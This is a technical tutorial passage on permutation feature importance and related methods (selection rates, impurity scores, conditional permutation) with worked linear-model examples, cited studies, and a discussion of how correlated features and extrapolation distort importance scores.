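# Permutation importance and selection rates: judging which input features a model relies on

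## What it means for a model to rely on an input feature

Feature importance is the study of how much each input to a model contributes to accurate predictions. A hospital may train a model to predict heart disease from age, cholesterol, type of chest pain and other measurements, then want to know which of them the predictions depend on. This is easy with a simple model, where one number describes each input's effect. Random forests (averages over many decision trees) and neural networks have no such number, so analysts probe them from outside. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values and measures how much the model's error grows. Selection rates come from training the model many times and counting how often each input is selected. Both methods score every input, but people often misread the scores by using them to answer the wrong question.

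### A small example and its vocabulary

A dataset here is a table in which each row is one case, such as a patient. One column holds the outcome, Y, and the other columns hold the features, X1, X2 and so on. Training is the search for a rule that predicts a row's outcome from its features. It produces a fitted model, which is a single prediction function with all its numbers fixed. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) calls the training procedure the learner and defines it as a map that takes a dataset and some settings and returns a model. The same learner will usually return a different model when given a different dataset.

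An artificial dataset makes this concrete. It has three features, X1, X2 and X3. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which means that its squared distance from its average is 1 on average. The three are independent, so the value of one gives no hint about the others. The outcome follows the formula

Y = 2·X1 + X2 + random error,

where the error averages 0 and has no connection with any of the features. X3 sits in the table but plays no part in the formula. X1 and X2 are signal features, the ones that enter the formula generating the outcome, and X3 is a noise feature, or decoy, with no information about the outcome. Whoever writes such a simulation knows the right answer beforehand, which nobody does with hospital records.

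The particular random errors in one simulated table are its noise draw. Suppose a learner receives 50 rows with one noise draw and returns

prediction = 1.94·X1 + 1.08·X2 + 0.11·X3.

These coefficients are invented, but fitted coefficients normally differ slightly from the true values, here 2, 1 and 0, because in 50 rows the noise happens to correlate slightly with the columns. A new draw of the noise would change all three coefficients.

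A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The most common loss for numerical outcomes is squared error. Take a row with X1 = 1, X2 = −0.5, X3 = 0.8 and a random error of 0.3. Its outcome is 1.8 and the model above predicts about 1.49, so the squared error is (1.8 − 1.49)² ≈ 0.10. The model's error is the average loss over many rows.

The choice of rows used to compute importance matters a great deal. On the 50 training rows, the coefficient of 0.11 on X3 seems to help, because training chose it to fit the errors in those rows. On new rows, it slightly increases the expected squared error, by 0.11², or about 0.012. For this reason, Ewald and colleagues recommend computing importance on held-out data, which are rows that played no part in training. They cite a demonstration in which some features made of random noise came out as important on the training rows.

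A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights or the order in which it receives the rows. Fitting a linear model by least squares involves no such choices, but training a neural network or a random forest does. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) therefore gives each trained model two subscripts, one for its training set and one for the algorithm's own randomness. Changing the seed leaves the table unchanged, whereas a new noise draw replaces the outcome column. With real data, only one noise draw is available.

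### The model, the learner and the data

The question "Which features matter here?" can't be answered without specifying what it is about. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in the paper introducing the *xplainfi* software package, distinguish three possible targets, which are a fitted model, a learner, and the data-generating process. The data-generating process is the real-world mechanism, or the formula in a simulation, that produces the rows.

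A fitted model's reliance on a feature is how much the error of its prediction function depends on that feature's values. For the model above, we study only the three coefficients 1.94, 1.08 and 0.11, not how training produced them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, chose the term "model reliance" over "importance" because analysts had been using "importance" both for what a model uses and for what holds in the population. The distinction matters in practice because equally accurate models can use different features.

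A question about the learner concerns what the training procedure tends to produce on fresh samples of a given size. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) treats a fitted model as one random draw from all the models its learner might have returned, and defines learner-level importance as the average importance over those draws. The paper compares the importance of a single random forest with an average over 15 retrained forests, using 918 heart-disease records. Both analyses ranked the same two features highest, the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain. But the single forest also ranked cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram high, while the average put sex and an exercise-related electrocardiogram reading next. In both analyses, the uncertainty intervals for all the other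 features included zero, so neither ordering of the rest deserves much trust.

A question about the data concerns the best possible prediction function, which an analyst would find with unlimited rows and a perfect learner. Under squared error, that function is the average outcome for each combination of feature values, which in the example is 2·X1 + X2. Nobody knows this function outside simulations. Burk and colleagues note that analysts must approximate it with a strong learner, often a combination of many model types, and that the work then looks very much like a learner analysis with a model that takes more computation. The two analyses differ more in what the analyst claims than in the code.

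How far apart can the learner's answer and the data's answer be? Averaging over retrained models removes the luck of any one training run, but it leaves whatever error the learner makes every time. Molnar and colleagues give the lasso as an instance, a method for training linear models that accepts some systematic error on purpose in return for steadier predictions. The lasso charges a fee for every unit of coefficient. Apply it to the example, with plenty of rows, and let it minimise half the average squared error plus 1.2 times the sum of the coefficients' sizes. Raising the coefficient on X2 from zero lowers the error term at a rate of at most 1 per unit and costs 1.2 per unit, so the coefficient stays at zero. The coefficient on X1 stops at 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The result is

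prediction = 0.8·X1,

and a thousand new training sets of the same size would give nearly the same model. A question about the fitted model or the learner gets the answer that X2 does not matter. A question about the data gets the opposite answer, because X2 is in the formula.

Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, show when importance for a fitted prediction rule ("extrinsic") matches importance in the population ("intrinsic"). They measure both by comparing predictions made with and without a feature. A fitted model's excess error is how much worse it does than the best possible model using the same features. Under squared error, extrinsic importance minus intrinsic importance equals the excess error of the fitted model without the feature minus the excess error of the fitted model with it. If both fitted models are close to the best possible,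 the two kinds of importance nearly agree. In the lasso case they do not, because the model given X2 gains nothing from it and so has the larger excess error.

### Reliance and relevance

A feature is relevant if it carries information about the outcome, whether or not a model uses it. The lasso model leaves a relevant feature unused, possibly because of its heavy penalty, but even the best possible model can do the same. Ewald and colleagues construct an outcome whose average depends only on X2, while X1 controls how widely the outcome scatters around that average. The best prediction under squared error is X2. X1 carries information about how far off that prediction is likely to be, but using it would not reduce the expected squared error. Whether the best model uses a relevant feature can therefore depend on the loss.

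The same guide also gives an example of reliance without relevance in a model that came out of ordinary training. The simulation has five features and 10,000 rows, 70% of them for training. The outcome depends on x4 and x5. It has no connection with x1, and x2 is an almost exact copy of x1. A linear model with interaction terms accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the outcome on held-out rows, yet it contained the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. The two halves cancel on real rows, so the term does no harm there. Scrambling x1 alone breaks the cancellation and raises the error. The fitted model therefore relies on x1, but a scientist would be wrong to conclude that x1 is related to the outcome. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) makes the general point that an account of a model can be faithful to the model and still misdescribe the population.

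A feature can be relevant because it is informative by itself, or because it adds information to the other features. These two senses of relevance can conflict when features are related. A near-copy of a useful feature is informative by itself but adds almost nothing to the original. A feature can also be uninformative by itself but useful alongside another. Suppose one sensor records the true signal plus some electrical interference, and a second records only the interference. The second sensor's reading has no connection with the signal, but subtracting it from the first recovers the signal exactly. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A good model ought to use it, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that permutation importance gives a suppressor a score above zero whenever it is correlated with the interference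 in the other feature. Whether that score is a mistake depends on which sense of relevance the reader means.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen base the choice on the decision being made. Someone looking for a cheap substitute measurement should ask what a feature can predict alone, while someone deciding whether to pay for one more measurement should ask what it adds to those already available. In the running example, the features are independent and their effects add up, so the two versions agree that X1 and X2 are relevant and X3 is not.

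### What people want the answer for

An auditor who asks whether a deployed risk score relies on race or sex is asking about that fitted model. A scientist looking for genetic features associated with a virus's resistance to an antibody is asking about the data. A team that wants to stop collecting some inputs is asking about the learning algorithm, because the team will have to train a new model without them.

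Auditors cannot always run the model they are auditing. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, without access to its workings. They trained flexible models to reproduce its scores and asked how heavily a model that reproduced them well could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes, as they state, that at least one of their well-performing models relied on those features to the same degree as COMPAS did.

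Scores for the fitted model, the learner and the data all describe prediction, not causation. Changing a good predictor may not change the outcome. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who finds that certain symptoms go with a disease, but treating the symptoms does not affect the disease.

An importance score doesn't show whether changing a feature would change Y. This is easy to forget in the running example, because its formula suggests that X1 produces Y. Suppose a second programmer draws Y first and then draws X1 and X2 using the probabilities that the original formula implies. The resulting tables would be statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so the same learners would return the same kinds of model and the same importance scores, even though changing X1 would now do nothing to Y.

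A feature can also affect the outcome without improving the prediction. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, describe a chain in which one feature acts on a second and the second acts on the outcome. For example, if a drug prevents strokes purely by lowering blood pressure, the column for the drug adds nothing to the prediction once blood pressure is in the table, even though the drug works. They also prove an exception for features whose values an experimenter assigns at random. Such a feature, taken by itself, is associated with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect on it. This guarantee comes from the random assignment, so no importance method can supply it for data collected without randomization.

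## How permutation importance is computed

Permutation importance measures how much one fitted model relies on each input feature. The calculation needs only the model's predictions, so it works for a random forest, a neural network or a proprietary formula.

### The algorithm

The analyst starts with a fitted model, a table of rows with known outcomes, and a loss. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes the standard procedure as follows.

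1. Run the model on the table as it stands and compute its average loss, e. This is the baseline error.
2. Pick a feature and shuffle its column. Every row keeps its outcome and its other features but receives this feature's value from a randomly chosen row.
3. Run the same model on the altered table, with no retraining, and compute the average loss again.
4. Subtract the baseline error from the new error.
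5. Restore the column and repeat steps 2 to 4 with a fresh shuffle, until there are K differences.
6. Average the K differences, then move on to the next feature.

If e₁, e₂, …, e_K are the errors after the K shuffles of a feature, its score is

importance = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K)/K − e.

If software measures performance with a score where higher is better, such as accuracy, it subtracts the score after shuffling from the original score, so a positive importance still means that shuffling made performance worse.

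Shuffling withholds a feature's information from a model that expects a value in every column. The column keeps the same values but loses its connection with the outcome. It also loses its connection with the other features, which is a problem when features are correlated. The procedure takes little compute because the model trains only once. With 20 features and 10 shuffles each, the analyst runs the model over the table 201 times, including once on the original data.

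### The score of a linear model

For a linear model under squared error, the score has a simple formula. Take one row and let r be the model's error on it, meaning the outcome minus the prediction. Let b be the coefficient on the feature, x the row's own value of it, and x′ the value that arrives from another row. The shuffle changes the prediction by b·(x′ − x), so the new error is r + b·(x − x′). Squaring it gives

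r² + 2·b·r·(x − x′) + b²·(x − x′)².

The first term is the baseline squared error, and step 4 subtracts it. If the model has the true coefficients, r is pure random error with no connection to x or x′, so the middle term averages zero. The last term contains the squared difference between two independent draws from the same column, which on average is twice the column's variance. This leaves

importance = 2·b²·variance of the feature.

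In the running example, the best prediction function is 2·X1 + X2 and every feature has variance 1. The permutation importance scores are 2·2² = 8 for X1, 2·1² = 2 for X2 and 0 for X3. X1's coefficient is twice X2's, but its score is four times as large.

If the analyst deleted X1 and trained a new model on the other two columns, the error would rise by 4, which is the variance that 2·X1 contributes to the outcome. Shuffling X1 raises the error by 8, and the factor of 2 arises because shuffling has two equal effects. The model loses the information in X1, which adds 4 to the error. It also still adds 2 times the X1 value to its prediction, although that value now comes from another row, and this adds the other 4.

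Because a fitted model's coefficients are slightly off, the score depends on which rows the analyst uses. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that a least-squares model scored on its own training rows has an expected score of 2·b² times the feature's sum of squared deviations from its mean. Dividing by the number of rows gives the variance form above. Least squares leaves the training errors uncorrelated with every column, so the middle term is exactly zero. The fitted model from the running example, with coefficients 1.94, 1.08 and 0.11, therefore gives the decoy X3 a training score of about 2·0.11² ≈ 0.024.

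On new rows the middle term doesn't vanish. The model's errors there include the unwanted piece −0.11·X3, and working through the algebra for independent features gives

importance = 2·b·(true coefficient)·variance.

The expected scores on new rows are then 7.76 for X1, 2.16 for X2 and exactly 0 for X3. X3 scores 0 because its coefficient of 0.11 adds the same small error on new rows whether or not X3 is shuffled.

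### Five rows and one shuffle

Those are averages over many rows and many shuffles. A single shuffle of a small table can give a value far from them. The table below shows an example, with the fitted model 1.94·X1 + 1.08·X2 + 0.11·X3 applied to five held-out rows before and after one shuffle of X3.

| Row | X1 | X2 | X3 | Y | Squared error | X3 after shuffle | Squared error after shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
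| 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.097 | −0.3 | 0.187 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.143 | 0.5 | 0.319 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.681 | 1.1 | 0.576 |
| 4 | −1.3 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −3.2 | 0.048 | 0.8 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.610 | −1.2 | 0.279 |
| Average | | | | | 0.316 | | 0.274 |

In row 1 the prediction moves from 1.488 to 1.367, further from the outcome of 1.8, and the squared error nearly doubles. In row 5 the prediction falls from 1.781 to 1.528, closer to the outcome of 1.0. The average squared error over the five rows drops from 0.316 to 0.274, so the score for X3 is 0.274 − 0.316 = −0.042. The score is negative because the replacement values happened to line up with the random errors in these rows, not because X3 hurts the model.

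Five values have only 120 possible orders, so we can compute every score that a single shuffle could produce.

| Feature | Lowest score | Average of all 120 | Highest score | Expected score on new rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | −0.21 | 5.24 | 10.51 | 7.76 |
| X2 | −0.26 | 0.76 | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| X3 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 |

Even X1, by far the strongest feature, can get a negative score if the shuffle only swaps its values in rows 3 and 5, because the swap partly offsets those rows' large random errors. Averaging over more shuffles reduces this noise but can't correct for an unrepresentative set of rows. The average for X2 over every possible shuffle is 0.76, while its expected score is 2.16. X2 has a variance of only 0.41 in these five rows, so shuffling it adds little error.

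### From random forests to any model

Breiman proposed the method in *Random Forests* (2001) as a first step towards interpreting forests. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, which leaves out roughly 37% of them. These out-of-bag rows can be used to test the tree without a separate test set. After growing each tree, Breiman shuffled one feature's values among its out-of-bag rows, ran the rows down the tree and saved the predicted classes. Once the forest was complete, he assigned each row the class that received the most votes from the trees that had not trained on it. He then reported the percentage increase in the misclassification rate over the unshuffled out-of-bag rate.

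One of the examples used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict each member's party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. Breiman then trained a forest on that vote alone, and its test error was 4.3%, about the same as with all 16. Shuffling and retraining agreed less well on a diabetes dataset. Shuffling ranked the second feature far ahead, followed by the eighth and the sixth. A forest trained on the second feature alone had an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all features. Adding the eighth feature reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding the sixth reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman's explanation was that the eighth feature repeats some of the second one's information, so a forest with both uses both, although it could predict about as well with one.

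Breiman's procedure depends on the trees. Fisher and colleagues generalised it to any prediction function by shuffling the inputs to the whole model, so that every tree in a forest receives the same altered table. Their definition starts from two independent rows, a and b. The switched error, e_switch, is the model's expected loss when the outcome and the other features come from row b and the feature of interest comes from row a. The original error, e_orig, is the ordinary expected loss. They define model reliance as the ratio

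e_switch / e_orig,

and they note that most of their results also hold for the difference, e_switch − e_orig. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. A ratio below 1 can be more than bad luck. It can happen when a model treats a feature as positively related to the outcome although the relation is negative, so that scrambled values do better than the true ones. Fisher and colleagues show that in many cases a model with a ratio below 1 has a rival that predicts at least as well and doesn't rely on the feature at all.

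The ratio and the difference can give quite different impressions of the same model. If the random error in the running example has variance 1, the best model's ratios are 9, 3 and 1. If the variance is 0.01, they become 801, 201 and 1, while the differences stay at 8, 2 and 0. The ratio has no units, which helps when comparing models of different outcomes, but it grows without limit as the baseline error approaches zero. Breiman's percentage rise is the ratio minus 1, expressed as a percentage, so a ratio of 3 is a rise of 200%.

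Fisher and colleagues also remove the randomness of shuffling. Their main estimator pairs every row with every other row's value of the feature and averages the n·(n − 1) losses. A random shuffle leaves one row in place on average, so shuffled scores come out too low by a factor of (n − 1)/n. This makes no practical difference with 1,000 rows, but in the five-row table it lowers the score for X1 from 6.55 to 5.24. When a table is too large for all pairs, they cut it in half and give each half the other half's values of the feature.

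### Training rows or held-out rows

X3 scored only 0.024 on the training rows because a linear model with three coefficients can't overfit much. A more flexible model can overfit far more. The lecture slides *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, from the SLDS statistics group at LMU Munich, show this with xgboost, a tree-based learner, trained with default settings on 50 rows of simulated data. The outcome and all 20 features are independent random numbers. Several features scored high on the training rows but none did on test rows, because the model had memorised accidental patterns that new rows did not contain.

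The right set of scores depends on the question. In *One Permutation Is All You Need*, Dorador (2025) objects to the usual preference for test data, arguing that training fixes the model's parameters, so whether the model overfits has no bearing on how much it relies on a feature. The argument is sound in that the xgboost model did use those random columns, but it fits a score based on changes in predictions, which Dorador uses, better than one based on changes in error. Changing X3 changes the running example's predictions on both training and new rows. The rise in error measures whether those changes matter for accuracy, and accuracy on training rows is partly due to overfitting. An analyst who wants to know which features help the model on future cases should therefore use held-out rows.

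Fisher and colleagues qualify this by proving that when the class of models is simple enough relative to the number of rows, the scores on training data are close to the population values for every model in the class at once. Breiman's method avoids scoring on training data by evaluating each tree on its out-of-bag rows, which were not used to train it.

The scikit-learn documentation advises checking a model's predictive performance on held-out data before computing permutation importance, because a feature with a low score in a poor model may be very important in a good one.

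### The choice of loss

The documentation uses a single linear model of diabetes progression to show how the choice of loss affects importance scores. The model's R² on held-out data, the share of the outcome's variation that it accounts for, is 0.356. The example shuffles each feature 30 times and lists the features whose average score is more than two standard deviations above zero. The table shows the scores under three performance measures.

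| Feature | Drop in R² | Rise in mean squared error | Rise in mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s5 (a blood measurement) | 0.204 | 1,014 | 0.081 |
| Body mass index | 0.176 | 873 | 0.064 |
| Blood pressure | 0.088 | 439 | 0.029 |
| Sex | 0.056 | 277 | not listed |

The first two columns carry the same information, because R² is just the mean squared error rescaled. The third column measures each error relative to the size of the outcome, and sex drops off the list even though the model is the same.

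The disagreement can be much larger. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses shuffling to find features it can delete from its recommendation models. Shuffling 189 groups of features together improved one model's ROC-AUC for predicting clickthroughs by 2.0% but worsened its PR-AUC by 3.8%. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, while PR-AUC puts more weight on how many of the top-ranked cases are truly positive. An engineer would delete the features if judging by ROC-AUC but keep them if judging by PR-AUC.

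For classification, the plain error rate is an especially coarse measure. It changes only when shuffling a feature changes a row's predicted class, so a large shift in the model's confidence may leave it unchanged. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, a statistical software manual, Breiman and Adele Cutler dropped the error rate in 2003 because it was too volatile when there were many features. They instead recommended the margin, which is the predicted probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

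### How many shuffles

Each shuffle gives an unbiased estimate of the average importance over all possible shuffles. Averaging K of these estimates keeps the result unbiased and divides the variance due to shuffling by K. Ten shuffles therefore reduce the standard deviation due to shuffling by a factor of about 3.2, and a hundred reduce it by a factor of 10.

Using more rows also reduces the noise from shuffling, often by more than repeating the shuffle does. Arun and colleagues prove that the shuffling variance of ROC-AUC is inversely proportional to the number of rows if the model scores each row separately. They then shuffled 381 feature groups ten times each, on 15,000 rows and on 150,000. With ten times the rows, the typical standard deviation fell by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2, close to the factor of about 3.2 that the theory suggests. At 150,000 rows, the ranking from one shuffle had a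 correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with the ranking from the average of the other nine.

They also compared two ways to use the same amount of computation. The rank correlation with a 1.5-million-row reference was 0.11 to 0.28 higher for one shuffle of 150,000 rows than for ten shuffles of 15,000 rows. The reference was also a single shuffle, so it is itself an estimate, from a larger sample. Rank correlation compares only the order of the features, not the accuracy of any one score. For smaller tables they still suggest three to five shuffles. The five-row table is an extreme case of the same effect, since adding shuffles never moves the score of X2 from 0.76 towards 2.16.

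More shuffles and evaluation rows can't show how scores would change with retraining, because they only measure the coefficients of one model (1.94, 1.08 and 0.11) more precisely. If retraining on a new noise draw gave X2 a coefficient of 0.90, its expected score on new rows would be 1.80 instead of 2.16. The "±" that software prints after a permutation score usually describes the spread across shuffles, so a narrow band shows only that the analyst shuffled enough. Burk and colleagues therefore treat repeated shuffling as a way to stabilize the score of a given model.

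### One fixed permutation instead of many random ones

Random shuffling adds noise to the score, so Dorador proposed in December 2025 to use one fixed rearrangement instead. The method sorts the column's n values, then replaces each value with the one n/2 places further along the sorted list, wrapping around at the end. Every value moves equally far in rank, and as far as possible. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same model and data gets the same score, which is useful for audits. A faster variant skips the sorting and moves each value n/2 rows down the table. With an even number of rows, this gives the same pairing as the half-split estimator of Fisher and colleagues.

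Dorador tested both variants in 192 simulated scenarios with 50 repetitions each. The scenarios varied the number of rows from 100 to 10,000, the number of features from 10 to 100, the noise level and the correlation between features, and covered both numerical and yes/no outcomes. All the fitted models were linear or logistic regressions, because their coefficients supply a correct answer to compare the scores with. For linear outcomes, the sorted version's scores had an average correlation of 0.953 with that answer, compared with 0.910 for ten random shuffles and 0.900 for one. The sorted version took about 25 milliseconds, and ten shuffles took 98.

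Most of this gain probably comes from the change of score rather than the fixed permutation. Dorador's method uses the average squared change in the predictions, while the random-shuffle baseline uses the change in error. In simulated data the rows are in no particular order, so moving values n/2 rows down is no better than any single random shuffle, but this unsorted variant still reached 0.941. Ten random shuffles, which cut the shuffling variance tenfold, gained only 0.010 over one. The change of score explains both results. For a linear model the change in prediction is b·(x′ − x), which contains none of the random error in the outcome, and the coefficients are the correct answer in the test.

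The sorted version also slightly favours yes/no features over numerical features whose values spread evenly over a range. In a yes/no column with equal numbers of each, the fixed shift flips every row, while a random shuffle flips half of them, so squared changes in prediction come out twice as large as under random shuffling. In an evenly spread column, they come out 1.5 times as large. The simulations could not reveal this bias because all the features within each scenario had the same distribution. In Dorador's mortgage dataset, which has five numerical and seven yes/no features, all the methods matched a least-squares model's coefficients almost perfectly, so the distortion may often be harmless. The proposal is a reasonable way to get reproducible scores, but the tests don't show that it beats random shuffling for forests or neural networks.

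### Why the scores need not add up

Because features can interact, their scores can't be read as shares of a total. Suppose that A and B are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (exclusive or, XOR). Neither feature alone helps predict the outcome, which is 1 half the time whatever the value of that feature. A model that has learned the rule makes no mistakes. Shuffling A changes its value in half of the rows, and each change makes the prediction wrong, so the error rate rises from 0 to 0.5. Shuffling B does the same. The scores add up to 1.0, twice the error rate of a model with no features, because each feature gets full credit for their joint effect. The ratio form of the score is undefined here because the baseline error is zero.

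The same double counting can distort a ranking. In another example from SLDS LMU, the outcome is x1·x2 + x3 plus noise, where every feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The product x1·x2 contributes as much to the prediction as x3 does. But each of the three features scores 2 under squared error, so x1 and x2 together seem to matter twice as much as x3.

In larger models, the sum of individual scores can also differ from the effect of shuffling the features together, because of overlapping features and limits on the metric as well as interactions. The Pinterest engineers selected 189 feature groups that, when shuffled one at a time, left the ROC-AUC of one model output unchanged or slightly better. The separate improvements summed to 6.6%, but shuffling all the groups at once improved ROC-AUC by only 3.1%. The gain peaked at 3.9%, when they had shuffled 64 groups. For the clickthrough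 output, the separate changes summed to a loss of 10.7%, but the joint shuffle produced a gain of 2.0%. When several features will be deleted, it is better to shuffle them together, using the same algorithm with step 2 applied to a set of columns.

### Impurity scores

Many tree libraries compute a second kind of importance score during training, with almost no extra computation. A decision tree splits its rows into groups, each time using the feature and cut-off that most reduce impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes are within each group. A feature's impurity score is the sum of the reductions from all the splits that use it.

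This score has two known faults. It is computed from the training rows, so a feature can score high merely because the trees used it to overfit. It also favours features with many distinct values. A tree can split a yes/no column in only one place but a numerical column with 500 distinct values in 499, and with so many candidates, some splits will fit the training data by luck. Hooker and Mentch mention this bias and a later method that corrects it.

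scikit-learn demonstrates the problem with data on Titanic passengers, adding one random numerical column and one random categorical column. Impurity scores can overstate the importance of the random numerical column, even though it has no connection with who survived. Permutation scores on held-out passengers avoid this, because shuffling a random column does not make predictions for new passengers systematically worse. Permutation scores on the training passengers can still overstate it, because the forest may have used the random numbers to memorise those passengers.

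## What the score means when features are correlated

The features in the running example have been independent so far, but in real tables they rarely are. Suppose X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, so X2 alone accounts for 81% of the variation in X1. Nothing else changes, so the best prediction function is still 2·X1 + X2. But the importance of X1 now depends heavily on the measure used and, for some models, on predictions for rows that could never occur.

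### Rows unlike any in the data

Shuffling X1 gives each row an X1 value from a different row but keeps its X2 value, which creates new combinations of ordinary values. If both features follow a bell curve, X1 and X2 differ by more than 1.5 in fewer than one in a thousand real rows, but in about 29% of rows after the shuffle.

Shuffling a feature can create impossible combinations of values. Hooker and Mentch describe a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. When the analyst shuffles pregnancy status, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who left high school before they were born.

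A model extrapolates when it makes predictions far from its training rows. Training reduces the model's error on the rows it receives, so it doesn't correct bad predictions for feature combinations that never appear in them. Held-out rows don't expose the problem, because they have the same correlations as the training rows. A model can therefore have excellent test accuracy and still make nearly arbitrary predictions on many of the permuted rows used to compute its importance scores.

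### Forests, neural networks and linear models

Hooker and Mentch, joined by Zhou for the 2021 journal version, tested how extrapolation affects importance rankings. They simulated an outcome from ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coefficients were 1 for x1 to x5, 0 for x6, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x7 to x10, and they added a little random error. Only x1 and x2 could be correlated, with the correlation setting at either 0 or 0.9. They trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model on tables of 2,000 rows, then averaged the importance ranks over 50 simulated tables.

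With independent features, all three models ranked the features by coefficient. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient as x1 and x2, and often above x9, whose coefficient is 1.2. The linear model's ranking did not change.

In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, so both should rank below x3, x4 and x5. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. In small tables, any correlation made x1 and x2 look more important than the three stronger features. As the tables grew, this error disappeared when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, the error shrank, but the average rank of x1 and x2 never fell below 5, compared with the correct value of 4.

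A smaller simulation shows how the error arises in a forest. The outcome is x1 plus noise, and a second feature, x2, has a correlation of 0.9 with x1, so the training rows lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Suppose shuffling x2 moves a row from (0.9, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), where there are no training rows. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same leaf, the final group its splits produce. If the tree reached this empty corner by splitting on x1, the leaf contains rows from the top of the diagonal and the prediction stays near 0.9. If it split on x2, the leaf contains rows from the bottom and the prediction drops towards 0.1. Many trees split on x2 because on real rows it is almost as good a guide as x1. The forest averages all the trees, so its prediction moves, its error rises, and x2 gets a positive score despite having no effect on the outcome.

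Neural networks have a different weakness. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of the same kind and found that the spread between their predictions grew sharply away from the diagonal. These fluctuations raise the score whether they go up or down, because the changes in prediction are squared.

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, including in corners with no data, so its score for a feature is still 2·b²·variance, regardless of correlation. In the running example, X1 still scores 8 and X2 still scores 2.

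The evidence that correlation inflates permutation importance is weaker for neural networks than for forests. Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-feature test at a correlation of 0.9, scoring the models on 2,000 fresh rows. The forest's scores for x1 and x2 were again inflated, but the network's stayed close to those for independent features. The network's mean squared error was about 0.01, which is the variance of the random error, while the forest's was 0.12. The test is easy for networks, because a network that has learned a straight-line formula almost perfectly will also extrapolate it correctly.

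### A score that more test rows cannot remove

In a linear model, a noise feature that correlates with a signal feature can get a positive score. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) prove this in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*. Their argument depends on small errors in the fitted coefficients.

To see it in numbers, move the correlation in the running example. Let X3, the decoy, have a correlation of 0.9 with X1, and let X2 be independent of both. Use the fitted model from before, 1.94·X1 + 1.08·X2 + 0.11·X3. The true coefficient of X1 is 2, so the model falls short by 0.06·X1. Because X3 tends to be high when X1 is high, the term 0.11·X3 makes up for part of that shortfall, and shuffling X3 takes this help away. With unlimited test rows, the score of a noise feature settles at

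2 × its coefficient × (the sum, over the other features, of each one's covariance with it × the shortfall in that feature's coefficient).

Covariance equals correlation here because the variances are 1. For X3 the formula gives 2 × 0.11 × 0.9 × 0.06 ≈ 0.012. When X3 was independent of the other features, its expected score was exactly 0.

The formula does not depend on the number of test rows. Adding test rows only makes the estimate of 0.012 more precise, and with enough of them X3 will eventually pass a significance test for importance. Chamma and colleagues show that these terms do not vanish as the test set grows if the training set stays fixed, contrary to what Mi and colleagues argued in 2021.

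More training rows help because they shrink the errors in the coefficients. For least squares with a random error of variance 1, the average score of X3 is about 8.5 divided by the number of training rows, or 0.17 with 50 rows and 0.0017 with 5,000. The average is positive because least squares tends to make opposite errors on two correlated features, overstating one when it understates the other. The 8.5 comes from 2·ρ²/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. This expression grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, and is about 99 at a correlation of 0.99.

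### Conditional permutation importance and LOCO

One way to avoid impossible rows is to redraw a feature so that it keeps its relation to the other features. Conditional permutation importance is the rise in the fitted model's error after such a redraw. Strobl and colleagues introduced it for random forests in 2008, shuffling values only among rows that were similar on the correlated features. Chamma and colleagues give a version for any model:

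1. Train a helper model to predict the feature from all the other features.
2. Split each row's value into the helper's prediction and the remainder, called the residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals across rows and add each one to the prediction for its new row.
4. Run the original model on the altered table and subtract the baseline error, as in ordinary permutation.

In the running example, where X1 and X2 are correlated, the best prediction of X1 is 0.9·X2. A row with X2 = 1.0 and X1 = 1.2 has a predicted X1 of 0.9 and a residual of 0.3. If the row gets a residual of −0.4 after shuffling, its new X1 is 0.5, which is a normal value for a row with X2 = 1.0.

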